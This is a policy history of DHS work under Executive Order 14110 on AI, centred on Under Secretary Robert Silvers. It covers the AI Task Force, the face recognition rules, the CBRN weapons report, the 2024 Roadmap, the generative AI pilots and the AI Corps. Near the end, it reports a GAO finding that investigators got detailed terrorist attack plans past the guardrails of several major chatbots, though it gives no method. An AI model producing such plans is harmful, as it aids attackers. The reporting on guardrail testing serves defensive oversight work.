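# Robert Silvers and the Department of Homeland Security's work under Executive Order 14110 on AI

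## Robert Silvers, the policy office and the first AI task force, 2021 to October 2023

Robert Silvers is an American lawyer who served under President Biden as Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy, and Plans at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). During his tenure, DHS took on one of the longest lists of tasks in Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. DHS uses AI heavily at borders and airports and helps private companies protect power grids, water systems and hospitals, so its decisions about AI affect many people who never deal with the federal government. Silvers's office was formally responsible for policy across the department, but other officials ran most of the AI programme, so his work has to be distinguished carefully from theirs.

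An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. It binds them without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. A president can use one to make a department write a report or set up an advisory board, but cannot use it to spend money that Congress has not approved or to exercise powers that no law provides.

### The department and its policy office

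*Homeland Security* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, described a department that had often struggled to become cohesive since 22 agencies merged to form it in 2003. The operating agencies, which DHS calls components, still do most of the work. Customs and Border Protection inspects people and goods entering the country, Immigration and Customs Enforcement enforces immigration law inside it, and Citizenship and Immigration Services decides immigration applications. The Transportation Security Administration screens air passengers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency handles disasters, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps public bodies and private operators defend their networks. The Coast Guard and the Secret Service are also part of DHS. A small headquarters under the secretary, who was Alejandro Mayorkas in the Biden years, oversees them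 all.

The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans (the policy office) is part of that headquarters. Gilmer profiled it in *Homeland Security ‘Nerve Center’ Chief Seeks Broad Policy Sway*, four months after Silvers took over. DHS had added the office in 2005, and in 2016 Congress raised its head from assistant secretary to under secretary but did not raise the office's rank within the department. On the organisation chart, the under secretary is level with the heads of several of the components he is supposed to coordinate. He can draft a department-wide policy, bring the components together to discuss it and take a recommendation to the secretary. If the head of the Transportation Security Administration refuses to go along, the under secretary has no authority to insist, and the matter goes to the secretary.

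The policy office's influence has varied with the people in it. Stewart Baker, its first head, told Gilmer that Secretary Michael Chertoff had treated it as third in the department, a standing that later faded. The Senate confirmed Chad Wolf as the first under secretary in 2019, but he left the post within hours to become acting secretary. Wolf thought the office lacked the resources and authorities it needed. GAO had already found that unclear roles were hampering the office's work. By statute, the office develops long-term plans, manages the department's leadership councils, coordinates its international work and takes on "such other responsibilities as the Secretary determines appropriate". That last provision lets a secretary assign AI to the office but does not require it.

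The Senate confirmed Silvers on 5 August 2021, according to Milken Institute's *Rob Silvers*. He had been assistant secretary for cyber policy at DHS under President Obama, had served as the department's deputy chief of staff and as a senior immigration official, and had worked on cyber matters in private law practice. As under secretary he chaired the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector members that investigated major cyber incidents. Silvers described his office to Gilmer as the department's "nerve center" and himself as a "neutral arbiter" among components that disagreed in good faith.

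The office's division for cyber, infrastructure, risk and resilience, under Assistant Secretary Iranga Kahangama, handled technology policy. According to *Office of Cyber, Infrastructure, Risk, and Resilience (CIRR)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the division develops and coordinates policy on those subjects across the department's components and advises the secretary. Kahangama came from the National Security Council, where he was the principal author of Biden's executive order on cybersecurity, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also lists Noah Ringler, an AI specialist in Silvers's policy office, among the contributors to the October 2023 order on AI, which the department then had to carry out.

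Before Silvers arrived, the policy office had led the drafting of DHS's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), which the outgoing Trump administration issued that December. The strategy had five goals: to assess how AI would affect homeland security, invest in the department's own capabilities, reduce the risks, build a workforce and earn public trust. DHS promised a companion plan with roles and timelines, and the policy office was to assess progress every year and report to the secretary. After Biden had left office, an audit by the department's inspector general, covered in Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, found that DHS had never produced the companion plan. By then the AI Task Force had taken over the job of updating the strategy.

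### The AI Task Force

Mayorkas created the task force by a memorandum of 20 April 2023 and announced it the next day in a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations. FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* lists the four tasks he set:

- use AI to screen cargo, identify goods made with forced labour and manage risk in supply chains;
- use it to detect fentanyl shipments, intercept the chemicals that go into the drug and target the criminal networks behind it;
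- apply it to digital forensic tools, to find and rescue victims of online child sexual abuse and identify the perpetrators;
- assess, with industry and academia, what AI means for the security of critical infrastructure.

Three of these involved deploying AI for the department's existing missions, and the fourth was an assessment of AI's possible effects on the country.

The task force had 45 days to produce a concept of operations with milestones for each task, and then had to report its progress every 60 days. MeriTalk reported a 60-day deadline for the first set of milestones. The task force's term was one year, which Mayorkas could extend. It also had to review and carry out the AI recommendations of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers.

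Mayorkas named Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, and Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, as co-chairs. Kusnezov oversaw the department's research and Hysen its computer systems, which suited a task force whose main work was getting tools into use. Silvers was not a co-chair. Neither FEDagent's account nor Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* mentions the policy office having a role in running the task force, although the office had led the 2020 strategy. According to the DHS announcement of September 2023, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties led a "Responsible Use Group" that oversaw the task force's projects and assessed their risks.

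Kahangama discussed the work that autumn in an on-stage interview reported by SC Media (2023). He said DHS had freed up millions of dollars to identify AI pilot programmes. He also said the task force was looking at future language models trained on protein synthesis and other biological knowledge, with the aim of setting guardrails on the making of dangerous materials. That subject was not among the four tasks in April. His remarks show that Silvers's division still followed the task force closely and could speak for it in public, but they do not establish that the division directed any of its projects.

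### Mace's objections

The first challenge from Congress came within a month, in a letter to Mayorkas dated 15 May from Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology (House Oversight Committee, 2023). Mace welcomed the task force's aims and made two complaints.

One of Mace's criticisms was that the task force ignored border security. By her figures, more than 2.76 million people had crossed the south-west border illegally in the 2022 fiscal year, yet the memorandum did not contain the phrases "border security", "illegal immigration" or "border patrol agents". She was right about the text, but her reading was a little narrow, since much of the work of stopping fentanyl and screening cargo happens at the border. On the day of the announcement, the Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas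 deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security* (2023) had presented the task force as a border measure. The four tasks did leave out migration, which was the omission Mace cared about.

Mace also complained that the task force added to an already fragmented federal approach. She listed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Commerce Department agency's plan for a report on AI risks, and a pending order on technology investment in China. All three examples came from outside DHS, so she was criticizing the administration more than Mayorkas. She wanted a single approach that would complement the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written at Congress's direction. She asked for a staff briefing by 25 May.

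If DHS answered the letter, neither side appears to have published the answer. The closest thing to a public reply came on 14 September 2023, when Hysen testified before Mace's subcommittee. His written testimony, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023), discussed the border first. At the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, officers have less than a minute to assess each of more than 40,000 vehicles a day. A machine learning model had taken under 1.4 seconds to flag a suspicious pattern in one car's crossing history. An officer sent the car for a second inspection, which found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. Referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year, and the Border Patrol had more than 200 surveillance towers that used computer vision to detect possible threats.

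This was good evidence that DHS already used AI at the border, but it did not answer Mace's question from May about how the task force would advise on the situation there. The letter does not come up in the House Oversight Committee transcript, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), and Mace put her own questions to the president's science adviser. She did cite a Stanford paper's criticism that DHS had left an important facial recognition programme out of its public list of AI uses. The sharpest question about the border came from Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former law enforcement officer, who worried that pattern-spotting software would dull officers' instincts. Hysen replied that the models only supported decisions and officers remained responsible for making them.

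### The September 2023 policies

On the day of that hearing, DHS announced two policies from the task force and named Hysen its first Chief AI Officer, responsible for governing the department's own use of AI. He stayed on as chief information officer.

Policy Statement 139-06 was the general policy on acquiring and using AI. Congress had required it in the defence authorisation act for the 2023 fiscal year, and Mayorkas signed it in August, according to Hysen. HSToday reported that under the statement, DHS may acquire and use AI only in keeping with the Constitution and other law, and only where it makes the department better at its missions. Components may not build systems that make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality, disability and other traits. The statement also bans AI that would enable "improper systemic, indiscriminate,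 or large-scale monitoring" of people. Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* quotes a further ban on using AI to profile or target people as reprisal, or solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

The words "inappropriate" and "improper" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies the rule, and "solely" could exempt an official who can name a second reason. The statement set out principles and left the working procedures for later. DHS was to develop a risk management framework for checking AI uses early in their life cycle, and to issue a formal directive within 12 months. DHS issued that directive, 139-08, in January 2025.

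Silvers first appears in the written record in this statement, which set up an AI Policy Working Group with him as one of its six founding members. The others were Hysen, Kusnezov, the chief procurement officer, the chief privacy officer and the head of the civil rights office. The group was to recommend a lasting system of governance to Mayorkas, in coordination with the task force, and to advise components on risks they had identified.

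Directive 026-11, on face recognition and face capture, was the more concrete of the two policies, with rules that an outsider could check. DHS committed to testing all uses of the technology for unintended bias and reviewing every system it already had. US citizens gained the right to opt out of face recognition for specific purposes outside law enforcement. DHS staff could not take a law enforcement or civil enforcement action based solely on a face match, and the privacy, civil rights and information offices were to review every new use.

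The directive also divided up the work. According to HSToday, Silvers was to lead the development of department-wide strategy and policy on face recognition and ensure compliance. Kusnezov was to design the tests. Hysen, as chief information officer, had the power to approve each use, acting with the head of the component concerned. In an emergency, a component head could ask Hysen for a 30-day provisional approval, and the under secretary for policy would receive notice of the request.

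### Silvers in Arlington, October 2023

Silvers gave his view of AI on 4 October 2023, less than four weeks before Biden signed the order, at an Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology conference in Arlington, Virginia. GovCIO Media's *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter* (2023) quotes him as saying that DHS should be "early and aggressive adopters of the technology". He said it should also lead in writing rules for its own responsible use of AI. His examples were detecting fentanyl, which is hard to find because the quantities are so small, and airport screening.

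For the companies that run critical infrastructure, Silvers promised guidance on how to test and audit AI systems, when to put a human into an automated process, and how to cope with a major failure. In an interview on the sidelines of the event, reported in Edwards's *Robert Silvers* (2023), he named the electricity grid, water supply, hospitals and financial markets as places where operators would deploy AI. He wanted anything that failed there to fail "safely, not catastrophically". He also told the audience that pending regulation would mandate certain baseline levels of safety and security, according to Nextgov's *DHS to release AI guidance for critical infrastructure* (2023).

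Silvers thought AI had so far helped the defenders of networks more than attackers, and that no "catastrophic" AI cyberattack had yet taken place. But he expected foreign adversaries to use AI and warned against being "Pollyannaish". He was more worried about China, which he said was establishing a presence inside American infrastructure networks. He also proposed judging any AI application by asking what its safety risks are in absolute terms, and then how safe it is compared with what people do now. The second question favours adoption wherever current practice is poor, which is consistent with Silvers's wish for his department to move early.

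GovCIO Media quotes Silvers as saying that officials "really have to be humble" about their understanding of AI, because the technology was complex and new and the government was competing with companies for scarce talent. He wanted to work "shoulder to shoulder" with the firms developing it. This was practical for a department short of specialists, but it also meant that DHS would learn about the risks of AI largely from the companies with the most to gain from its spread.

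## The executive order's tasks and the report on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, 2023 to 2024

Biden assigned almost all of DHS's work under Executive Order 14110 to "the Secretary of Homeland Security", which left Mayorkas to decide who would do it. The under secretary for policy does not appear in the passages of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that set out the department's main tasks. The largest tasks went to CISA and to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), a headquarters office that helps other agencies detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Most deadlines were counted from 30 October 2023.

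| Task | Deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Collect AI risk assessments for each infrastructure sector | 90 days, then yearly | The federal agency for each sector, coordinating with CISA |
| Write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators | 180 days | CISA |
| Create an AI Safety and Security Board | None | Office of Partnership and Engagement |
| Try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in civilian government systems | 180 days; results at 270 | CISA |
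| Report to the president on AI and CBRN threats | 180 days | CWMD |
| Design stress tests for the screening of synthetic DNA orders | 180 days after the White House set screening standards | DHS secretary; no office specified |
| Ease visas and immigration routes for AI experts | 90 to 180 days | DHS secretary, partly with the State Department |
| Set up a programme against theft of AI-related intellectual property | 180 days | National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center |
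| Plan work with allies on AI risks to infrastructure | 270 days; report to the president 180 days later | DHS secretary, with the State Department |

For the DNA task, the White House science office was to write standards for how companies that make genetic material to order should check orders and customers. DHS would then test how well the checks worked and report every year. On immigration, DHS had to publish a guide in several languages for AI experts, release data on how these experts had used the immigration system, and continue rewriting the rules for the H-1B, a work visa for skilled foreigners. In its work with allies, DHS was to persuade other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines. This task was the closest to Silvers's own remit because the policy office coordinates the department's international work by statute.

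DHS would write the infrastructure guidelines but not decide whether they became binding. Biden gave the national security adviser and the White House budget director 240 days after the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps to make them mandatory, in whole or in part. Silvers had told his Arlington audience in October that baseline requirements were coming, and this provision was the closest the order came to them. CISA's guidelines came out on 29 April 2024, so the period ran until late December, less than four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

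Some outsiders doubted that DHS was the right department for so much of the order's work. Just Security's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* cited a Brennan Center report that had found a lack of transparency in the department's automated immigration and customs systems. The article also pointed to a DHS app whose facial recognition had failed for Black users, and suggested that perhaps the department should improve its own record before leading others.

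### Silvers at State of the Net, February 2024

Silvers discussed the department's work under the order on 12 February 2024 at State of the Net, an internet policy conference, about eleven weeks before the main deadlines. His interviewer, Shane Tews, said that Silvers was responsible for much of the order. According to the transcript, State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Under Secretary Robert Silvers* (2024), he spoke for the department as a whole and did not say which tasks were his.

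He began by objecting to the "doom and gloom" he heard at AI events. He said AI would cure cancer and help people who had started with fewer advantages, for example through a chatbot that helps someone write a first résumé. On infrastructure, he repeated his Arlington remark about AI failing safely, and added that DHS would write guidance for the companies that build AI models as well as for infrastructure operators. He also mentioned the task on biological weapons, and said the department was doing all of this "not with a goal of tamping down the technology".

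Asked whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, Silvers said "the jury is still out". He saw more promising defensive use under way than actual hostile use, but called this "a snapshot". Criminals were already using language models to write more convincing fraudulent emails, and foreign governments were experimenting with deepfakes. Silvers had given the same view in October, but was now a little more cautious about how long it would hold.

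Derek Wyatt, a former British member of parliament, asked whether the United States would join a world AI body if one came about. Silvers did not commit himself, saying it was "an open question" what global governance "if any" would look like. He thought officials should be humble about specifying it so early. In the meantime, the government was talking to Britain and the European Union and encouraging leading companies to make voluntary commitments. He thought American companies were ahead of China's, but not by enough to justify complacency.

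Alex Howard asked Silvers whether DHS would ever suspend its use of facial recognition if it found widespread errors. Silvers listed the safeguards, including automatic deletion and audits, and conceded that the technology could be "a tool for repression" in the wrong hands. He did not say what evidence would lead to a suspension. Howard had also looked through the AI uses on the department's website and had not found the fentanyl work that Silvers often cited. Silvers agreed that DHS should explain its uses of AI better, because public trust depended on it.

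### The April 2024 deadline

DHS (2024) published its infrastructure guidelines on 29 April and credited CISA with leading them. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), they cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how an operator designs or installs AI. The advice follows the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Operators did not have to follow it. All the sector agencies had sent DHS the risk assessments behind the wider programme by January 2024, as required, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, found that none had fully addressed the six activities that auditors considered the foundation of such an assessment. GAO concluded that DHS needed to give the agencies better guidance.

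DHS had announced the AI Safety and Security Board the week before. Silvers had said in February that DHS was modelling it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which he chaired, but DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) gave it a purely advisory role under Mayorkas and made the Office of Partnership and Engagement responsible for balancing its membership. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and IBM, along with the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, public officials, academics and civil rights leaders. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, saw a conflict of interest because firms selling closed models could advise against open ones on safety grounds and profit from the advice. On the call announcing the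 members, Mayorkas had said it was very important to include the main developers of such a powerful tool. He had also exempted the board from the law that normally opens federal advisory committees to public scrutiny, which made Thacker's concern harder to dismiss. In November 2024 DHS published the board's main product, a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for keeping AI safe in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

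The policy office explained the programme in public while CISA and CWMD delivered the documents. On 29 April Kahangama spoke at Georgetown about the department's role in managing cyber and AI risks, then joined a discussion with Ringler, his colleague from the policy office, and a Georgetown researcher. CSET describes Ringler's job as including developing and implementing AI policies "across cyberspace and critical infrastructure". This coordinating work fits the division's remit and covers the same subjects as CISA's guidelines, but it does not show that Silvers's staff wrote them. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, presented the guidelines as her agency's work.

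### The CBRN report

For the weapons report, Biden told DHS to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, consider how AI could help counter them, and consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and independent model evaluators. Biological weapons were the priority. The report was to assess which types of model posed a risk and make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" their training, release and use. Biden also told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

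Mayorkas gave the task to CWMD. A 2018 law authorizes the office, a witness told Congress in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024). Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, a lawyer who had previously worked on privacy and cybersecurity at Disney, led the office. Callahan told the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then repeatedly circulated the findings among other federal agencies.

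DHS sent the report to the White House in late April and at first released only a fact sheet. It published the full 24-page report in June, on Friday the 21st according to MeriTalk and on Monday the 24th according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* said DHS published it apparently because presidential advisers had suggested doing so.

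CWMD's central finding was that widely available AI could make it easier for people to make or use chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory remained an obstacle even for people with the knowledge, although CWMD worried that laboratories which customers operate remotely might weaken it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Axios' *DHS* (2024) lists high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data among the problems CWMD found in existing chemical and biological models. CWMD expected further development to reduce these problems.

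CWMD was equally concerned about gaps in American regulation. The country had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development, and responsibility was split among agencies that did not always share information. Biological and chemical security rules had known weaknesses, and CWMD thought wider use of AI could make deliberate misuse and accidents more likely. As an example, Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. CISA had used that programme to regulate high-risk chemical plants until Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

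The recommendations cover most of the route from scientific data to a physical product. CWMD wanted criteria for keeping the most sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which AI could train, and stricter credentials for access to high-risk ones. For the models themselves, it proposed:

- a standard framework for testing before release, including tests by third parties, and for reporting hazards afterwards;
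- test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- federal guidance on specialised biological and chemical models, with finer-grained choices about how much of the code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) to release;
- protection of weights against theft and leaks, including by insiders;
- training in CBRN threats for model evaluators who pass background checks or hold security clearances.

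FedScoop could not tell from the report what the test questions would involve in practice. Setting the thresholds is the hard part, because someone has to decide which answers would meaningfully help an attacker, and the people best able to judge may be unable to publish their reasons. CWMD partly recognised this difficulty when it also asked for common federal guidance on what information about AI and CBRN to classify.

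For later stages of the process, CWMD asked for more oversight of remotely operated laboratories and for suppliers of high-risk tools and services to verify their customers. It suggested that biological laboratories consider appointing an official to monitor the point where digital designs become physical materials. It also recommended a "safe harbor" for people who reported a vulnerability or a mistake. Callahan told Nover that this might mean protection from civil or criminal action for someone who had inadvertently created a new threat, and might require new regulation.

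The remaining proposals were for government agencies to add AI to existing plans on biodefence, food security and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, share intelligence about it with state and local authorities, and agree on how to oversee AI in chemical and biological research. CWMD also wanted agencies to use AI, and saw promise in it for disease surveillance, tracing an attack to its source and monitoring compliance with weapons treaties.

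The report's recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office would look for ways to carry them out through existing coordination groups and White House efforts, and would include AI in its threat assessments.

### Callahan's case for voluntary standards

Press coverage was more alarming than Callahan's own statements. In *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, Barr (2024) reported that AI would help such people "conceptualize and conduct" attacks. Callahan told Washington AI Network that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". The two statements are compatible, since Barr's is a forecast and Callahan's describes the summer of 2024, but someone who read only the headlines would have missed the difference. Callahan told Nover that studying the subject had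 left her "more sanguine". Making a weapon was still physically hard, and each step between an idea and its execution gave the authorities a chance to stop it.

She based her case for acting early on online advertising in the early 2000s. Companies had signed up to voluntary rules to avoid legislation, but each interpreted them differently, which led to a "race to the bottom". She saw the same danger in the voluntary safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Developers wanted to do the right thing but had no shared method. Some had hired chemists and biologists, while others relied on their ordinary security teams. CWMD therefore recommended giving developers benchmarks and codes of conduct, mainly through the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute. It did not want the government to test private models itself.

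Callahan asked for no new regulatory powers "in the first instance". She cited Mayorkas's view that regulation reacts too slowly to new threats, and said that export controls, privacy law and criminal law already gave the government considerable powers. Yet by her own account the advertising rules had failed partly because nobody really enforced them. Common standards would have dealt with the inconsistency, but companies could still have ignored them, and her suggestion that breaking a voluntary commitment could bring civil penalties was untested. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models, and CWMD's recommendations were much more about oversight than regulation.

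This approach was less effective for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once others have copies. Axios placed the report in the middle of the debate over open models. Callahan told Nover that the report had not focused on them and that she cared more about what data a model contained. Controlling the data would help with future models, open or closed, but much of the relevant biology and chemistry was already public and some was already in existing models.

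The report relied mostly on expert judgment. Callahan described consultations and interagency review, but did not describe an experiment in either interview comparing what people could do with and without AI. Consultation was a reasonable way to find gaps in the law and differences between companies' practices, but it could not measure how much a given model would help an attacker. CWMD also depended on the developers for much of what it knew about their models. The report was narrower than its title, because CWMD concentrated on chemical and biological threats and left radiological and nuclear ones to a classified Energy Department report. CWMD also had an interest in showing that its work mattered. Congress had nearly let the office expire while its staff were writing the report, and Callahan said the report demonstrated the office's value. That might have been a reason to exaggerate the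 danger, but she played it down in her public statements.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

About a year after Callahan said "not yet," two AI companies reached less reassuring conclusions. In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had tested their own models, as CWMD had recommended.

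Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported GAO's finding in November 2026 that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. Building a working biological or chemical weapon takes much more than a plan, so the finding is stronger evidence about guardrails than about CBRN capability. History also gives some reason for caution. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, notes that terrorists after 9/11 experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. Officials in DHS's science directorate are nevertheless preparing for a different threat. They told Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they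 detect biological agents.

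## The Roadmap, the AI Corps and the rules for the department's own AI, 2024 to January 2025

While CISA and CWMD worked on the order's national tasks, DHS was also expanding its own use of AI and writing rules for it. Eric Hysen, the chief information officer and Chief AI Officer, was mainly responsible for that work. Silvers took part as a founding member of the AI Policy Working Group and as the official in charge of policy on face recognition.

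### The Roadmap

DHS published its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap, a plan for the year, on 18 March 2024. Mayorkas and Hysen announced it, according to Security Today's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). In their opening letter, they called it the "most detailed AI plan put forward by a federal agency to date", Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap* (2024) reported. The plan had three parts, which DHS called lines of effort.

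The roadmap's first goal was to use AI in the department's missions while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. AFCEA's *DHS Releases AI Roadmap for 2024* lists trials of large language models, of AI for inspecting vehicles and cargo without opening them, and of AI for finding security flaws. The chief information security officer was to host an exercise called HackDHS as part of an effort to get security researchers to look for weaknesses in the department's systems. Mondaq's *DHS plans to enhance its AI procurement strategy in 2024* reports that DHS also promised more department-wide policy to build on its 2023 statement.

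The second line of effort was AI safety and security nationwide. CISA would publish security guidance, CWMD would draft the CBRN report, and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), would help AI developers protect their intellectual property from theft. Biden had already ordered most of this work, so DHS was largely scheduling it. The third and vaguest line of effort was to lead through partnerships with industry, other governments and universities.

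AFCEA's summary lists tasks for CISA, CWMD, Homeland Security Investigations and the chief information security officer, but none for the policy office. A short summary could easily have left out a smaller assignment, but the main commitments belonged to other parts of the department.

### The three pilots

The most closely watched part of the Roadmap was three trials of generative AI, systems that produce text or other material on request. DHS offices and agencies had submitted dozens of proposals, and Hysen picked the three he thought would best test whether the technology was useful to the department, MeriTalk reported. Each team worked with specialists in privacy, cybersecurity and civil rights.

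Hysen chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to try a variety of tools, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon provided cloud computing, according to PYMNTS's *Department of Homeland Security First Gov’t Agency to Embrace AI*. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* also names the three model developers, without matching them to pilots.

Homeland Security Investigations tried a system based on a large language model to search and summarise investigative reports, aiming to speed up cases involving fentanyl networks and child sexual exploitation. DHS later referred to "open-source models" when describing the pilot. This suggests the system used Meta's models, because Meta was the only one of the three developers then releasing its main models for anyone to download.

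At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a model drafted sections of hazard mitigation plans for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. These plans set out how a community will limit the damage from floods, fires and other disasters. Citizenship and Immigration Services used chatbots to train officers who interview refugees and asylum seekers. Government Technology's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Road Map, Pilots* describes training materials that would adapt to each officer to help trainees learn more and remember it longer.

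DHS reported on all three on 30 October 2024, the first anniversary of the order, and called the tests successful. The details, in FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*, were thin:

- Citizenship and Immigration Services had received positive reviews from the officers who tried the training, and would go on assessing it.
- Homeland Security Investigations would "continue to test and optimize" the models it was using.
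- FEMA had found that helping users to understand AI, and getting feedback from communities, was "an important first step" before adding it to an existing process.

Only the first of these is a result, and it measures satisfaction. Trainees can enjoy a practice interview and learn little from it, so the reviews did not show whether officers remembered more, which was the pilot's goal. Investigators would have needed to know how often the system missed a relevant report or put something false in a summary. FEMA seems to have been saying politely that communities were not ready to use the tool.

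FedScoop's account gives no costs, error rates or comparisons with earlier methods, so it doesn't show whether any of the pilots was worth the money. DHS said it had learned about the tools' "limitations" as well as their effects, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). MeriTalk described the October milestone as the end of a first phase, which is fairer than calling it a success.

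On 7 January 2025 DHS published the Generative AI Public Sector Playbook, which drew on its experience with the pilots. DHS (2025) presented it as practical steps for federal, state and local officials, with examples from the department's own work. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) connected it to DHS's promise in the Roadmap to learn from the pilots. The Playbook could be useful advice on running a trial, even though the pilots had produced little public evidence about the tools.

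### The AI Corps and DHSChat

DHS announced the AI Corps in February 2024, with 50 posts in the office of the chief information officer. In Arlington, Silvers had given a shortage of specialists as one reason for humility, and the Corps was the department's main response to that shortage. Mayorkas said in Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) that new flexible hiring practices for AI jobs let DHS recruit faster and compete better with private employers.

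Pay remained a difficulty. Describing the department's special hiring system for cybersecurity staff, Hysen (2024) told Congress in June that a federal job might not match private salaries. The system also covered some AI specialists and took market pay into account.

DHS had received more than 2,000 applications for the AI Corps by March and 3,000 by April. By June, according to Federal News Network, Mayorkas was citing more than 6,000 "expressions of interest", which may be a looser count. The total eventually passed 14,000. These figures show that the posts were attractive, but give little indication of how many applicants could do the work.

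The first ten members of the AI Corps joined in June 2024. Some were already in government, including a director from the Pentagon's AI office, and others came from large technology companies, startups and research. Michael Boyce, a former White House budget official, became the Corps' first director. The Corps had hired 31 people by the end of October and had about 50 by January 2025, so DHS filled the posts in less than a year.

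The Corps's best-known product was DHSChat, a chatbot for the department's own staff. Boyce (2024) announced it on 17 December in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, for all of the roughly 19,000 employees at headquarters and selected users in ten operating agencies. MeriTalk reported that it worked within a secure environment and could summarise documents, write computer code and take over repetitive work such as data entry. Staff had previously been able to use some commercial chatbots after training and signing an agreement on how to behave, but DHS controlled this one itself.

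In a survey, users estimated that DHSChat saved them 30 minutes a day. That would be a large gain across thousands of employees, but people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and enthusiasts are the most likely to answer. Some of the saved time may also go into checking the chatbot's work. DHS would have needed to time similar tasks with and without DHSChat to know the real figure.

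### Reviewing AI that affects rights or safety

On 28 March, the White House budget office, OMB, carried out part of Biden's order by issuing a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had to identify every AI use that affected people's rights or safety, such as helping to decide whom to search or detain, and apply minimum safeguards by 1 December 2024. If an agency could not apply them to a system in time, it had to stop using that system or get an extension from OMB.

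Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, described how the department classified its AI systems. The senior AI official in each component first classified that component's systems, with help from lawyers and technical experts. At headquarters, the offices responsible for information technology, privacy and civil rights reviewed the classifications. Hysen then made the final decision as Chief AI Officer. Because he also ran the information technology office, he oversaw one of the three reviews that informed his decision. The policy office had no step of its own.

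DHS listed 158 active AI uses in December 2024, up from 67 in 2023. The increase does not reliably measure how fast DHS was adopting AI, because OMB had widened the reporting rules and Hysen's staff had searched for systems that earlier lists had missed. The staff had also merged similar entries and marked ideas that DHS had never put into practice.

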